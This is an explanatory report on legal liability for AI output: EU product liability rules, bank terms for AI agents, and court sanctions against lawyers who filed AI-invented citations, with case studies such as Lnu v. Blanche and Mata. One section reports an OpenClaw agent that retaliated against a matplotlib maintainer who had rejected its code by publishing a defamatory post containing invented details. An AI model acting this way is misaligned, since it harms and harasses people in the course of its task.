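Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and many are late. In the summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December. People generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law gives effect to it, so an Austrian with a claim may have to wait.

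A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission published in September 2022, would have dealt with claims based on fault. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* explains that the proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. It would also have created a *presumption of causality*. If an injured person showed that a developer had neglected a relevant duty, a court could in some cases presume that the neglect led to the harmful output, and the developer would have to disprove that link.

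The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, citing "No foreseeable agreement" (IAPP, *European Commission withdraws AI liability directive from consideration*, 2025). It formally withdrew the proposal that October.

*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that incidents involving AI agents have since revived the argument. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a liability law. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

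Kokalari's answer is weak on compensation, because the AI Act mainly sets duties that regulators enforce and gives an injured person no general right to damages. But the charger is a poor comparison for most messages. The new product rules cover the injuries and property damage an exploding charger causes, but not the financial loss a false email usually causes.

### Terms that move the loss

Contracts can move a loss from one party to another. Developers' terms of service commonly disclaim any promise that the output is accurate, make the user responsible for checking it, and cap what the developer owes. Suppose Dana has paid her client $750 and the developer's terms cap claims at $100. She could recover at most $100 from it, even if a fault in its software caused the mistake, unless a court refused to enforce the cap.

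The client never agreed to those terms, so the cap does not bind him. If he can prove a tort case against the developer, he can claim his full share from it. But some terms, especially in business contracts, include an *indemnity*, a promise by the user to reimburse the developer for claims by others. The developer could then pay the client and recover the money from Dana. The EU's product directive forbids contract terms that limit what an injured person can claim, but only for the kinds of damage it covers.

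Recipients of an agent's messages also write terms, and a bank is a recipient when an agent tells it to pay someone in a customer's name. *‘You don’t want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in October 2026 that the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them. ActuIA reported that the bank also warned customers that they would bear any losses if they gave an agent their login details. *JPMorgan, Citibank y Bank of America avisan* (Qué!, 2026) lists four more American banks that had changed their terms by late November to make customers responsible for the errors of agents they authorise: Citibank, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens.

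American law limits how much consumers can lose through electronic transfers they did not authorise. The limit generally does not apply if the customer gave the means of access to whoever made the transfer, at least until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting it. That exception was written for access given to people, and the banks' new terms seem designed to get the same result for software without waiting for a court to decide.

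### An agent with no known owner

All these rules assume that the injured person can find somebody to sue, which Scott Shambaugh could not do in February 2026. He is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts in Python. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes what happened after he rejected a code change from an account called MJ Rathbun.

The account belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, free software that people can install on their own computers. Matplotlib requires a human who understands each change, and Shambaugh had set this task aside for beginners to learn on. The agent researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. It hallucinated some of the details. About a quarter of the comments he saw online supported the agent.

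Calling someone insecure is usually an opinion, which American defamation law protects. The invented details would be a better basis for a claim, if they harmed Shambaugh's reputation, but he had no known defendant. He wrote that whoever deployed the agent was responsible in theory, but that in practice nobody could find out whose computer it was running on. Anyone can set up OpenClaw without identifying themselves. An American claimant can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to order a website to hand over its information about an account. This takes time and money, and the website may have only an email address.

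Six days after the post appeared, the operator came forward anonymously. They called the agent a "social experiment" and said they had neither ordered the post nor read it before publication. They said they mostly sent the agent replies of five to ten words. When it reported comments on its work, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's file of standing instructions included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech".

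Shambaugh put the chance that the agent wrote the post without direction or approval at 75%. He put the chance that an operator ordered or approved it at 20%, and the chance that a human pretending to be an AI wrote it at 5%. The activity record somewhat supports the first explanation, since the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. But an operator could have sent a message at any time in that period, and nobody can check the anonymous statement.

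If the operator ordered the attack, this was ordinary defamation with a new tool. If not, a claimant would have to show negligence, and the operator's own account provides much of the evidence. They told the agent to blog in public, gave it a combative character, and dismissed its questions. In California, they could not argue in their defence that the agent acted autonomously. A comment from the agent's account had made a similar argument, suggesting that an operator can do little to an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. The operator could have switched it off, but left it running for six days after the post.

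Claims against the other possible defendants are unlikely to succeed. The operator had switched between models from several providers, so no one company could see everything the agent was doing. The EU's product liability directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and it wouldn't cover damage to reputation. In the United States, federal law largely shields websites from liability for what their users post. The harm fell on Shambaugh, who spent hours that same day on a reply.

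He has called for operators to be liable for their agents, for agents to be traceable to their owners, and for platforms to have a duty to enforce both. Ordinary tort law already provides much of the liability, but not the traceability. That would be hard to achieve through the software, because people can run OpenClaw privately and change it as they like. Platforms could ask who is behind an account before it posts, but then human users might lose their anonymity too.

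A second falsehood in the same affair was handled differently. The news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations that Shambaugh had never written, because a reporter had used AI to produce them. In this case Shambaugh knew where to complain, and within days the site had taken the article down and admitted the fabrication, and the reporter had apologised.

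## What does a lawyer answer for when AI drafts a court filing?

A lawyer who signs a court filing answers for everything in it, including citations that an AI agent invented and the lawyer never read. The operator whose agent attacked Scott Shambaugh could stay anonymous, but a court filing must name someone who takes responsibility for it, so judges know whom to punish.

### What a signature certifies

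Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 is the main rule for civil cases in the federal trial courts. Disputes over sanctions often centre on it (Richmond, 2025, *Rule 11 Signature Requirement*). Rule 11(a) requires at least one lawyer to sign every paper that a represented party files (reproduced in Justia, *Rule 11*).

Rule 11(b) attaches a promise to the paper. Whoever presents it certifies four things to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances":

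- They are not filing it for an improper purpose, such as harassment or delay.
- Its legal arguments rest on existing law, or on a serious argument for changing the law.
- Its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation.
- Its denials of the other side's factual claims have a reasonable basis.

An argument that rests only on an invented case fails the second test. A lawyer's sincere belief that the case was real is no defence, because a reasonable inquiry would have included looking it up.

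Suppose Dana had hired a lawyer, Ruth, to recover her $2,400 in a state court with a similar rule, and Ruth's agent had invented the decision on late payment. Ruth would break the rule by filing the claim, and could break it again by relying on the decision at a hearing, since Rule 11(b) also covers "later advocating" a paper. According to Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, if her opponent asked for sanctions, she would normally have 21 days to withdraw the paper first, and any penalty could be no heavier than deterrence requires. The 21 days don't apply when the judge raises the problem.

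Under an earlier version of Rule 11, quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc.* (1991), a signature certified that the signer "has read" the paper. The current text omits those words, but a lawyer can hardly make the reasonable inquiry it requires without reading the paper. In *Rules Suggestion*, Barksdale (2026) asked the federal rules committee to add a certification about generative AI, partly because some judges see a gap in the rule.

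Many states have a close copy of Rule 11, such as Tennessee Courts' *Rule 11.02*. The federal appeals courts have separate rules, which require a signature on every brief and legal authority for every argument. An advisory note in the Ninth Circuit's *Circuit Rule Revisions 2025* (2025) explains that the signer attests to having reviewed the filing and "is responsible for its contents", even if generative AI produced it.

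### The invented cases in *Lnu v. Blanche*

Mike Singh Sethi and William Rounds, lawyers at an immigration firm in Orange, California, represented a family seeking asylum. Only Sethi's name appeared on the briefs. According to the Ninth Circuit's disciplinary order of 3 June in *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the opening brief cited two cases that never existed, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", and attributed quotations to two real opinions that did not contain them. The government's answering brief didn't mention either problem.

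Rounds noticed the two nonexistent cases while preparing for the hearing. Sethi then filed a motion to correct the brief. He called the citations "typographical errors" and substituted two real cases with similar names, *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. The substitutes didn't support the brief's main points either. Sethi had cited "Eduardo" to show that reports on conditions in a country can support an asylum seeker's fear of persecution. *Udo* mentions such reports once, to distinguish an older case in which they had "little probative value".

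At the hearing, Rounds blamed the errors on "a copy and paste error or something like that". When the judges asked about generative AI, he told them three times that nobody had used it. About a minute and a half after the first denial, he conceded that its use was "possible". It then emerged that Sethi had only reviewed the briefs, that the person who wrote them did not yet have a law licence, and that no licensed lawyer had read the cases.

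The judges ordered both men to show why they should not face discipline. By then the court had found misdescribed cases in the reply brief and five more citations to nonexistent cases in two of Sethi's other appeals. One was "Eduardo" again, with the same volume and page number, so somebody may have copied it. The lawyers responded that the firm employed unlicensed law graduates to write its legal arguments, prohibited AI and told the writers to check their own citations. The lawyers did "not normally vet citations" themselves. They now accepted that the writers had probably used AI.

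The court fined each man $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. They had to send the order to their clients, their opponents and the presiding judge in every pending case. For two years, every lawyer at the firm must also include a statement under penalty of perjury in each filing. In it, they must disclose whether anyone used generative AI, name the tool, and certify that the signing lawyer has personally reviewed the filing and that its citations and quotations refer to existing authority.

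The Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' decisions, then suspended Sethi for the same six months. *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (Mullane, 2026) applied the suspension to the Board, the immigration courts and the Department of Homeland Security. A suspension that broad probably costs an immigration lawyer far more than $2,500. The family had won their appeal in November 2025, seven months before the court disciplined their lawyers.

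### Signing and filing

The judges held that lawyers break the rules "at the point of signing and filing", not while researching or drafting, and they did not punish anyone for using AI. Most of the rules therefore apply in the same way whether a false citation came from software or from the lawyer. If Ruth's agent invents a case, she has done nothing wrong if she deletes it before filing, but she breaks the rules by filing it, even if she didn't know that her assistant had used an agent.

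This principle is easy to apply when a person reviews the draft before it is filed. But an agent with Ruth's login could draft, sign and file within a minute, and she might not learn of it until afterwards. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 5, a filing through a lawyer's electronic account counts as signed if it bears her name and she authorised it. Ruth might argue that she never authorised this particular filing. But if she gave the agent her login and told it to "handle the case", a court would probably give that argument little weight. She would also have to explain why she let software file anything unsupervised.

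The Ninth Circuit drew on a study of legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues to divide hallucinations into fabrications and inaccuracies. "Eduardo" was a fabrication because no such case exists. Sethi's use of *Singh v. Gonzales* was an inaccuracy because he cited it for the point that small translation errors don't discredit an asylum seeker, when *Singh* actually concerned a late request to reopen a case. Some AI companies count only fabrications as hallucinations, so by their definition a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would never hallucinate.

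The judges thought inaccuracies might do more damage in the long run, because they are harder to notice. A database search for "Eduardo v. Garland" would find nothing, but *Singh* exists, so only someone who read it would see the problem. In the study's 2024 tests, leading legal research tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers, counting both kinds of error. The judges accepted that the rates may have fallen since. The statement that the firm must now file certifies only that the authorities exist, so the lawyer's promise of personal review has to cover whether they support the argument.

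The court allowed for real typing errors, and its order seems to contain one. It gives the volume number of a California case, *Noland v. Land of the Free*, as 114 in most places but 336 in one. A reader can still find the right case from the name and page number. Nobody could have found *Udo* from the "Eduardo" citation, because the name, volume and page were all different.

### Competence, diligence, candour and supervision

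As well as the courts' rules on filings, lawyers must obey their state's rules of professional conduct. Most states base these on model rules from the American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation.

*Competence* means having and applying the knowledge and skill that the work requires. Under the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a lawyer must reasonably understand what an AI system can do and how it fails before using it. She must then apply her own judgment to its output. The Ninth Circuit similarly held that removing fake cases is only the minimum, and that a competent lawyer must also "read and reason".

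*Diligence* is the duty to do the work with proper care. The judges treated it together with competence, but a lawyer can be competent without being diligent. Competence to use AI for research requires knowing that models invent cases, and a lawyer who knows this but files the draft unread still lacks diligence. Sethi's firm had banned AI, so it presumably knew something of the risk, but the ban did not help him because the duty to check citations applies to human drafts too.

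The duty of *candour* forbids a lawyer to tell a court something she knows is false, or to leave her own earlier false statement uncorrected if it matters. This is the only duty for which the source of the mistake is important. A lawyer who discovers a hallucination in her filing must immediately tell the court and her opponent, say what kind of error it is and explain how it happened. In one of his other appeals, Sethi replaced two invented cases with real ones and described the originals as "errors". The judges found this insufficient because he still hadn't admitted that the original cases didn't exist.

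They attributed the severity of the punishment to this repeated lack of candour, and suggested that an early admission and apology might have led to a lighter one. But their finding that the men *knowingly* lied is open to some doubt. They inferred it from the citations, which no typing error could plausibly have produced, and from the fact that Rounds soon retreated from his denials. Rounds certainly had no basis for saying that nobody had used AI, but he may have been reckless and believed what he said. Neither man asked for an evidentiary hearing, which might have settled the point, and Sethi later disputed the finding before the Board of Immigration Appeals.

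The duty of *supervision* makes lawyers responsible for how they manage other lawyers and staff. The judges observed that Sethi's firm may have broken this rule and the ban on practising law without a licence. A lawyer may use an unlicensed person's preparatory work if she makes it part of her own, and the judges did not see how Sethi and Rounds could have done that without reading the cases. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) extends the duty to software by treating AI as a "non-lawyer assistant". California's committee instead places the supervision of "technological agents" under the duty of competence. That fits better with the view that software is a tool, though in either state the lawyer has to check the work.

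### From chatbots to agents

Most American guidance on AI and legal ethics starts from the ABA's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. The opinion is advisory. It says lawyers should reasonably understand the tools they use and remain fully responsible for the result. It also warns that submitting AI-generated work without independent verification can breach the duties of competence and candour. How much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task.

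That advice suits a chatbot that only produces a draft, but an agent can also act on what it drafts. The Alabama State Bar gives the example of an agent that detects a new file, drafts a response to the other side's request for evidence, emails it to the client and puts the filing deadline in the calendar, all without a lawyer's involvement.

In August 2025, California's Supreme Court directed the State Bar to consider guidance on agentic AI. Mohebbi and Brewer report in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (2026) that the working group watched live demonstrations of agents before revising the state's 2023 guidance. The committee also proposed changes to the official comments on six conduct rules, but not to the rules themselves.

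Under the new California guidance, lawyers must not let AI systems "autonomously file documents, communicate with the court, or make representations on the lawyer's behalf", and a lawyer must review and approve every document before it goes to the court. The important word is probably "autonomously", so if Ruth reads and approves the final text, an agent that merely uploads it seems no more objectionable than a secretary who does so. But if the agent changes a paragraph after she approves it, she has not reviewed the document the court receives.

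Outside the courtroom, the State Bar of California says that the more an agent can do without asking, the stronger the lawyer's controls must be. An agent must not send client information outside the firm without appropriate safeguards and human review, a rule that would cover many emails to opposing lawyers. A junior lawyer also can't excuse a breach by saying that a senior lawyer told her to use the agent that way.

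Alabama's advice on agents goes further by recommending a documented human check before an agent takes *any* action on a client's matter. It also recommends written limits on what the agent may do alone and regular audits of its activity logs. Taken literally, the first recommendation would require Ruth to approve every calendar entry, leaving little that the agent could do alone. The recommendations are best practices, so a lawyer who skips one hasn't necessarily broken a rule. But after a bad filing, a disciplinary panel could well ask why she ignored it.

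### Does reading everything defeat the purpose?

The Mississippi Bar's *Ethics Opinion No. 267* (2024) argues that if lawyers must repeat all of a tool's work by other methods, "there is no point in using those tools in the first place". It tells lawyers to "trust but verify", and adopts a passage from the ABA's opinion under which a tool designed for legal work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer has had good experience with it. In the ABA's example, a lawyer who has tested the tool's summaries on a small set of contracts and found them accurate needn't reread a large set by hand.

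The National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) objects that vendors constantly change their tools, so a lawyer's experience with a tool last week may not predict its reliability today. The ABA calls the technology "a rapidly moving target". The article also objects that the guidance's contract example omits how much is at stake and whether the test documents resemble the rest.

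Even a tool that never changed would be hard to test well enough for court filings. Suppose it gets one citation in twenty wrong, at random. If Ruth checks twenty citations, she has a 36% chance of finding no mistakes. If that reassures her and she files a brief with thirty unchecked citations, there is a 79% chance that at least one is wrong. That error rate might be tolerable in a first sort through old contracts, where somebody will look again at the important ones, but a single invented case in a brief can be enough for a sanction.

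Under *Lnu*, the person who files a brief in the Ninth Circuit must read the authorities it cites, which largely settles the matter for court filings there. The ABA's passage is still useful for other work, such as generating ideas.

Checking a brief takes less work than producing one, which is the better answer to Mississippi's complaint. Finding the right cases and building an argument from them can take far longer than confirming that each case supports the sentence that cites it. The Alabama State Bar imagines an AI drafting in ten minutes a brief that would have taken a lawyer four hours. If the brief cites twelve cases and Ruth needs ten minutes to check each, she still saves an hour and fifty minutes. If it cites twenty-five, she saves no time. The duty to read therefore gives her a good reason to cite fewer cases.

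But the saving is limited by how much Ruth can read, and better drafting software can't change that. An agent could draft fifty briefs overnight, but she could properly read only a few of them the next day. She can't pass all the reading to cheaper staff either, as the title of Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) makes plain. Sethi and Rounds told the court that they had hired a licensed lawyer to read every brief their writers produced. Under the court's reasoning, that is enough only if the new lawyer also signs the briefs.

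## How have courts punished lawyers for unchecked AI filings?

American judges at first imposed modest fines on lawyers who filed citations that AI had invented. Since the summer of 2025 some judges have also removed lawyers from cases, suspended them or made them pay the other side's legal fees. A typical fine is still a few thousand dollars.

### From *Mata* to *Withers*

The first prominent case was *Mata v. Avianca*, which Judge P. Kevin Castel decided in New York in June 2023. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, lawyers for a man suing the airline Avianca over an injury used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline and the court questioned these decisions, the lawyers stood by them and filed what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also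 written. Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith. He fined two of them and their firm a total of $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

Castel also listed the harms of fake opinions, in a passage that Kevins (2026) quotes in *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C*. The other side spends money exposing them, the court loses time, and the client may miss out on arguments that real cases would have supported. Fake opinions can also get into legal databases. Castel attached the fake opinion *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* to his ruling as an example. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American research services, both loaded its full text, with links to other fake cases, and removed it within days.

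The table shows some of the main American cases since then. It draws on Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a list kept by a legal AI vendor with links to the courts' orders.

| Case | Date | What was false | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Johnson v. Dunn*, federal court, Alabama | July 2025 | Five citations | Three lawyers reprimanded, removed from the case and referred to the state bar |
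| *Noland v. Land of the Free*, state appeals court, California | September 2025 | 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief, and more in the reply | $10,000 fine |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, federal court, Oregon | December 2025 | 15 cases and 8 quotations | $15,500 penalty, the other side's fees, and dismissal of the claims |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit | February 2026 | 16 quotations and 5 other serious misstatements | $2,500 fine |
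| *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Sixth Circuit | March 2026 | More than two dozen fake citations and misstated facts | $15,000 for each of two lawyers, plus their opponents' appeal fees and double costs |
| *United States v. Farris*, Sixth Circuit | April 2026 | 3 quotations and 2 misdescribed cases | No pay for the appeal, removal, and referral for possible discipline |
| *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, federal court, Mississippi | June 2026 | Invented cases from both sides | Two lawyers barred from the district for two years and fined $2,500 and $3,500; two others removed and fined $1,000 each |

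Fines have not risen steadily. The fine in *Fletcher* was half the size of the one in *Mata*, although it fell on a single lawyer. Other punishments have changed more. The judge in *Johnson* used them instead of a fine because she thought reprimands and modest fines had failed to deter lawyers.

*Couvrette* shows how legal fees can turn a seemingly moderate penalty into a very large bill. The judge charged $500 for each of the 15 invented cases and $1,000 for each of the 8 invented quotations, for a penalty of $15,500. In March 2026 the court added $94,704.38 for the other side's legal fees, bringing the two lawyers' total to $110,204.38. The fees were about 86% of that total, so the bill depended much more on how much work the opponents had to do than on the number of fakes. The total was the largest American sum in Charlotin's data when Vaquill checked it in October.

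An Oregon state court calculates penalties with a formula that seems to use the same amounts. In *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor and Cannabis Commission* (March 2026), a brief contained at least 15 invented cases and 9 invented quotations. The formula gave a penalty of at least $16,500, but the court imposed $10,000, partly because the lawyer had explained himself and adopted new procedures.

Most cases end in far lighter penalties. An early-May snapshot of Charlotin's database has 15 entries about American lawyers dated between 23 April and 6 May 2026. Seven list a sum of money, with a median of $2,500. In the other eight, the courts gave warnings, struck out briefs or ordered the lawyer to explain.

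In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court fined the lawyer Stephen Aarons $5,000, held him in contempt and referred him to a disciplinary board over a brief appealing a client's murder conviction and life sentence. The brief described testimony from witnesses who did not exist, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Aarons had given ChatGPT a computer-generated trial transcript and other papers, expecting "a bulletproof summary". Looking up every case in the brief would not have exposed the false testimony, because that required comparing the brief with the trial record.

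### Who in the team answers?

When several lawyers work on a filing, judges usually punish both whoever drafted the false text and whoever signed it. In *Johnson*, a partner used ChatGPT without checking the results, and two colleagues signed the filing. The judge punished all three, but not the firm or two other lawyers. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a Wyoming case from February 2025, the judge fined the drafter $3,000 and revoked his permission to appear. Two lawyers who had signed without reading the filing were fined $1,000 each.

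Being absent or busy is a poor excuse for a lawyer who signs a filing. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) describes a case in which a partner was on a family vacation when the brief was filed. The judge imposed a $3,000 fine on each co-counsel who had signed it. She spared a junior lawyer, who had no supervisory authority and whose bosses had put him in a difficult position.

Courts are less consistent about *local counsel*, lawyers based in the court's area who work alongside colleagues from elsewhere. In *Withers*, the judge fined the local lawyers and removed them from the case, although they had neither written nor reviewed the filings. But Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware fined only two of three lawyers who had broken the conduct rules, $3,000 each. The third, the local counsel, said he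 had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility anyway. Local counsel are perhaps the closest human parallel to a person whose agent sends messages unread, because they put their names on text that somebody else produced. *Withers* suggests that courts are unlikely to be lenient with such a person.

A law firm can be punished too. Under Delaware's version of Rule 11, a firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations except in "exceptional circumstances". The state's Court of Chancery applied this rule in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a dispute over legal fees. Richard Rollo, a partner at Richards, Layton & Finger, had signed a brief that contained invented quotations and misdescribed cases. In a July order, the judge, Will (2026), wrote that a lawyer cannot meet his duties by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program".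 She ordered Rollo and the firm to explain why she should not punish them.

Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. He had used a search tool that he was testing for the firm, passed the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. On 13 November Vice Chancellor Will ordered him to pay $2,500 personally (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*). She excused the firm because its policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training. This is a generous reading of "exceptional circumstances", since many large firms could point to a policy and a course. The firm avoided a penalty because of these safeguards, even though they had not stopped the person leading its AI work from filing a brief he had not checked.

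Checking a filing with more AI tools doesn't excuse the lawyer who signs it. The lawyer in *Noland* wrote his own drafts, had ChatGPT "enhance" them, and used other AI platforms to check the results for mistakes, but he did not read the final versions before filing. The court held that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified". A lawyer who uses one agent to check another's work would be in much the same position.

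### What happens to the client's case

Clients sometimes suffer for their lawyers' mistakes. The *Couvrette* judge dismissed the claims *with prejudice*, meaning the client can't bring them again. In *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce case, Nebraska's Supreme Court struck a brief with 20 problematic authorities and dismissed the appeal. These clients may have malpractice claims against their lawyers, but they would generally have to prove that they could have won the original case.

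Many courts try to avoid punishing clients for their lawyers' unchecked filings. The Oregon court in *Doiban* accepted a corrected brief. Aarons's client still has his murder appeal, which a public defender now handles. The clients in *Leiske* won their fee dispute in February, nine months before the court fined their lawyer. But removing a lawyer also burdens the client, because a replacement must learn the case and somebody must pay for the time. In *Withers*, the judge removed lawyers on both sides.

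False citations can also affect a judge's ruling. Charlotin's database lists both the prosecutor and the trial judge in *Payne v. State*, a Georgia criminal case, as users of AI-generated authorities. In May 2026, the state's Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order and sent the case back, giving the defendant another chance at a ruling. The Supreme Court also imposed a six-month suspension from appearing before it.

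### Does it help to own up?

*You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* (Belanger, 2025) reviewed 23 cases of sanctioned lawyers. In many of them, judges noted that admitting AI use was the simplest way to avoid or reduce a sanction. The lawyer in *Fletcher* did not mention AI in her first response, and the Fifth Circuit told her that she would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had accepted responsibility. The lawyers in *Whiting* refused to answer the court's questions and called its order void. The Sixth Circuit never established whether they had used AI, but it punished them more heavily than most. A New York lawyer blamed viruses and malware on his computer and paid $1,500.

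A lawyer's admission of AI errors has to be complete. In *Couvrette*, a lawyer deleted the invented cases from the briefs but left the statements of law they had supposedly supported. The judge called this a "coverup". Rollo also left errors in place. He admitted using AI and filed a corrected brief a day after his opponents exposed the errors, but the brief still contained several false statements about real cases, with only the quotation marks removed. He then complained that his opponents should have discussed the matter with him before telling the court, and Will answered that there was nothing to negotiate.

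The penalties themselves don't clearly show that honesty earns lawyers lower penalties. The judge in *Wadsworth* counted the drafter's honesty in his favour, but still fined him $3,000, which was more than the lawyer in *Fletcher* was fined. In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit credited a court-appointed lawyer with a prompt and candid response. It still refused to pay him for the appeal, had him replaced and referred him for possible discipline, although every case he had cited was real. These comparisons prove little because the courts, the years and the number of errors all differ, and the best evidence that honesty lowers penalties is that judges repeatedly say it does.

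Denying AI use does little to protect a lawyer from sanctions. In *Cassata*, decided in January 2026, a New York lawyer said she had not used AI but had copied from another lawyer's brief on Westlaw without checking it. That brief cited nonexistent cases, and a judge had already condemned it for that. Justice Linda Kevins doubted the denial but held that the conduct was sanctionable either way. She thought trusting an AI might be "slightly less offensive" than copying the brief unchecked.

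### The English approach

The leading English judgment is *Ayinde*, from June 2025, in which the High Court dealt with two cases together. In one, a junior barrister had cited five nonexistent cases while representing a man seeking emergency housing from a London council. Another judge had already ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs. The High Court found that her conduct met the threshold for contempt of court, which can lead to prison. It referred her to her regulator but did not start contempt proceedings, partly because she was inexperienced and questions remained about her supervision. In the other case, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done the research himself with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking the citations. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator too.

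English judges leave most of the punishment to regulators, while American judges often fine lawyers as well as referring them to regulators. But the English court warned that deliberately putting false material before a court could, in the worst cases, amount to perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

The warning has not ended the problem. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies relied on an invented ruling. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), by the barrister Matthew Lee, reached 100 cases in October, but that total covers the whole United Kingdom and includes suspected cases.

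### Are there more cases or fewer?

Charlotin's database is the usual source for worldwide numbers. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). It counts decisions, not filings, and includes those in which the court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin also adds some in which AI use was only alleged. He does not count false citations that nobody noticed or that the judge ignored. About 60% of the American entries concern people without lawyers.

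By the UNC Law Library's count, Charlotin had 1,058 American cases in early June, while Lexis had put a warning label on 889 and Westlaw on 797. The library notes that all three include only cases in which somebody got caught and the court reported it.

The number of cases Charlotin recorded rose sharply from 2025 to 2026 and then seems to have fallen during 2026, so reports of a rise and reports of a fall can both cite him. Robert gives Charlotin's 2026 figures as 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The total is 1,390, compared with about 940 for all earlier years together. Among American lawyers alone, Vaquill counted 14 decisions in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October.

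The fall is less certain than the rise, because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave his total as 712 at the end of December 2025. If about 940 of the present entries date from before 2026, he has since added about 230 from those years, an increase of about a third. He will probably add to the recent quarters as well. The drop from the first quarter to the third was only 19%, so late additions could remove much of it. The fourth quarter was little more than half over, so its figure is almost no evidence of a fall yet.

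Decisions also come long after the filings they concern. The opponents in *Doiban* pointed out the fakes in April 2025, and the court ruled eleven months later. In *Leiske*, almost ten months passed between the brief and the fine. A decision from the summer of 2026 may therefore concern a brief from the previous winter, when lawyers were using older models.

Charlotin thinks the fall is real and largely credits better AI models and tools. He also told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered". This view is more credible because he has built a citation checker and so has some interest in the problem seeming large. But *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites the Fifth Circuit's observation that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law. These are harder to spot than a nonexistent case, so the number of cases may have fallen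 partly because fewer errors are detected.

### Do the punishments deter?

Several judges doubt that fines deter lawyers from filing unchecked AI work. The Sixth Circuit wrote in *Whiting* that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate". But judges see the lawyers whom earlier fines failed to deter, not those who read their cases more carefully because of *Mata*. A rising number of cases doesn't prove that deterrence failed either, because lawyers now use AI far more. Brinsa reports a Stanford study of civil complaints in Santa Clara County, California, which estimated that the share of lawyers' complaints with signs of AI assistance rose from about 5% in 2024 to about a third in 2026. If use grew that fast elsewhere, false citations per AI-assisted filing may well have fallen even while the total rose.

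Punishment may have had little to do with that. People without lawyers mostly receive warnings, so if heavy penalties were changing lawyers' behaviour, lawyers should make up a shrinking share of the cases. Their share of the American cases was about 40% in both June and October 2026. This is a rough test, since the figures are cumulative and the delay between filings and decisions hides recent changes. That delay also means the heavy penalties of spring 2026 came too late to explain much of a fall in decisions that summer. So far, the evidence fits Charlotin's explanation, that models have improved, at least as well as it fits fear of sanctions.

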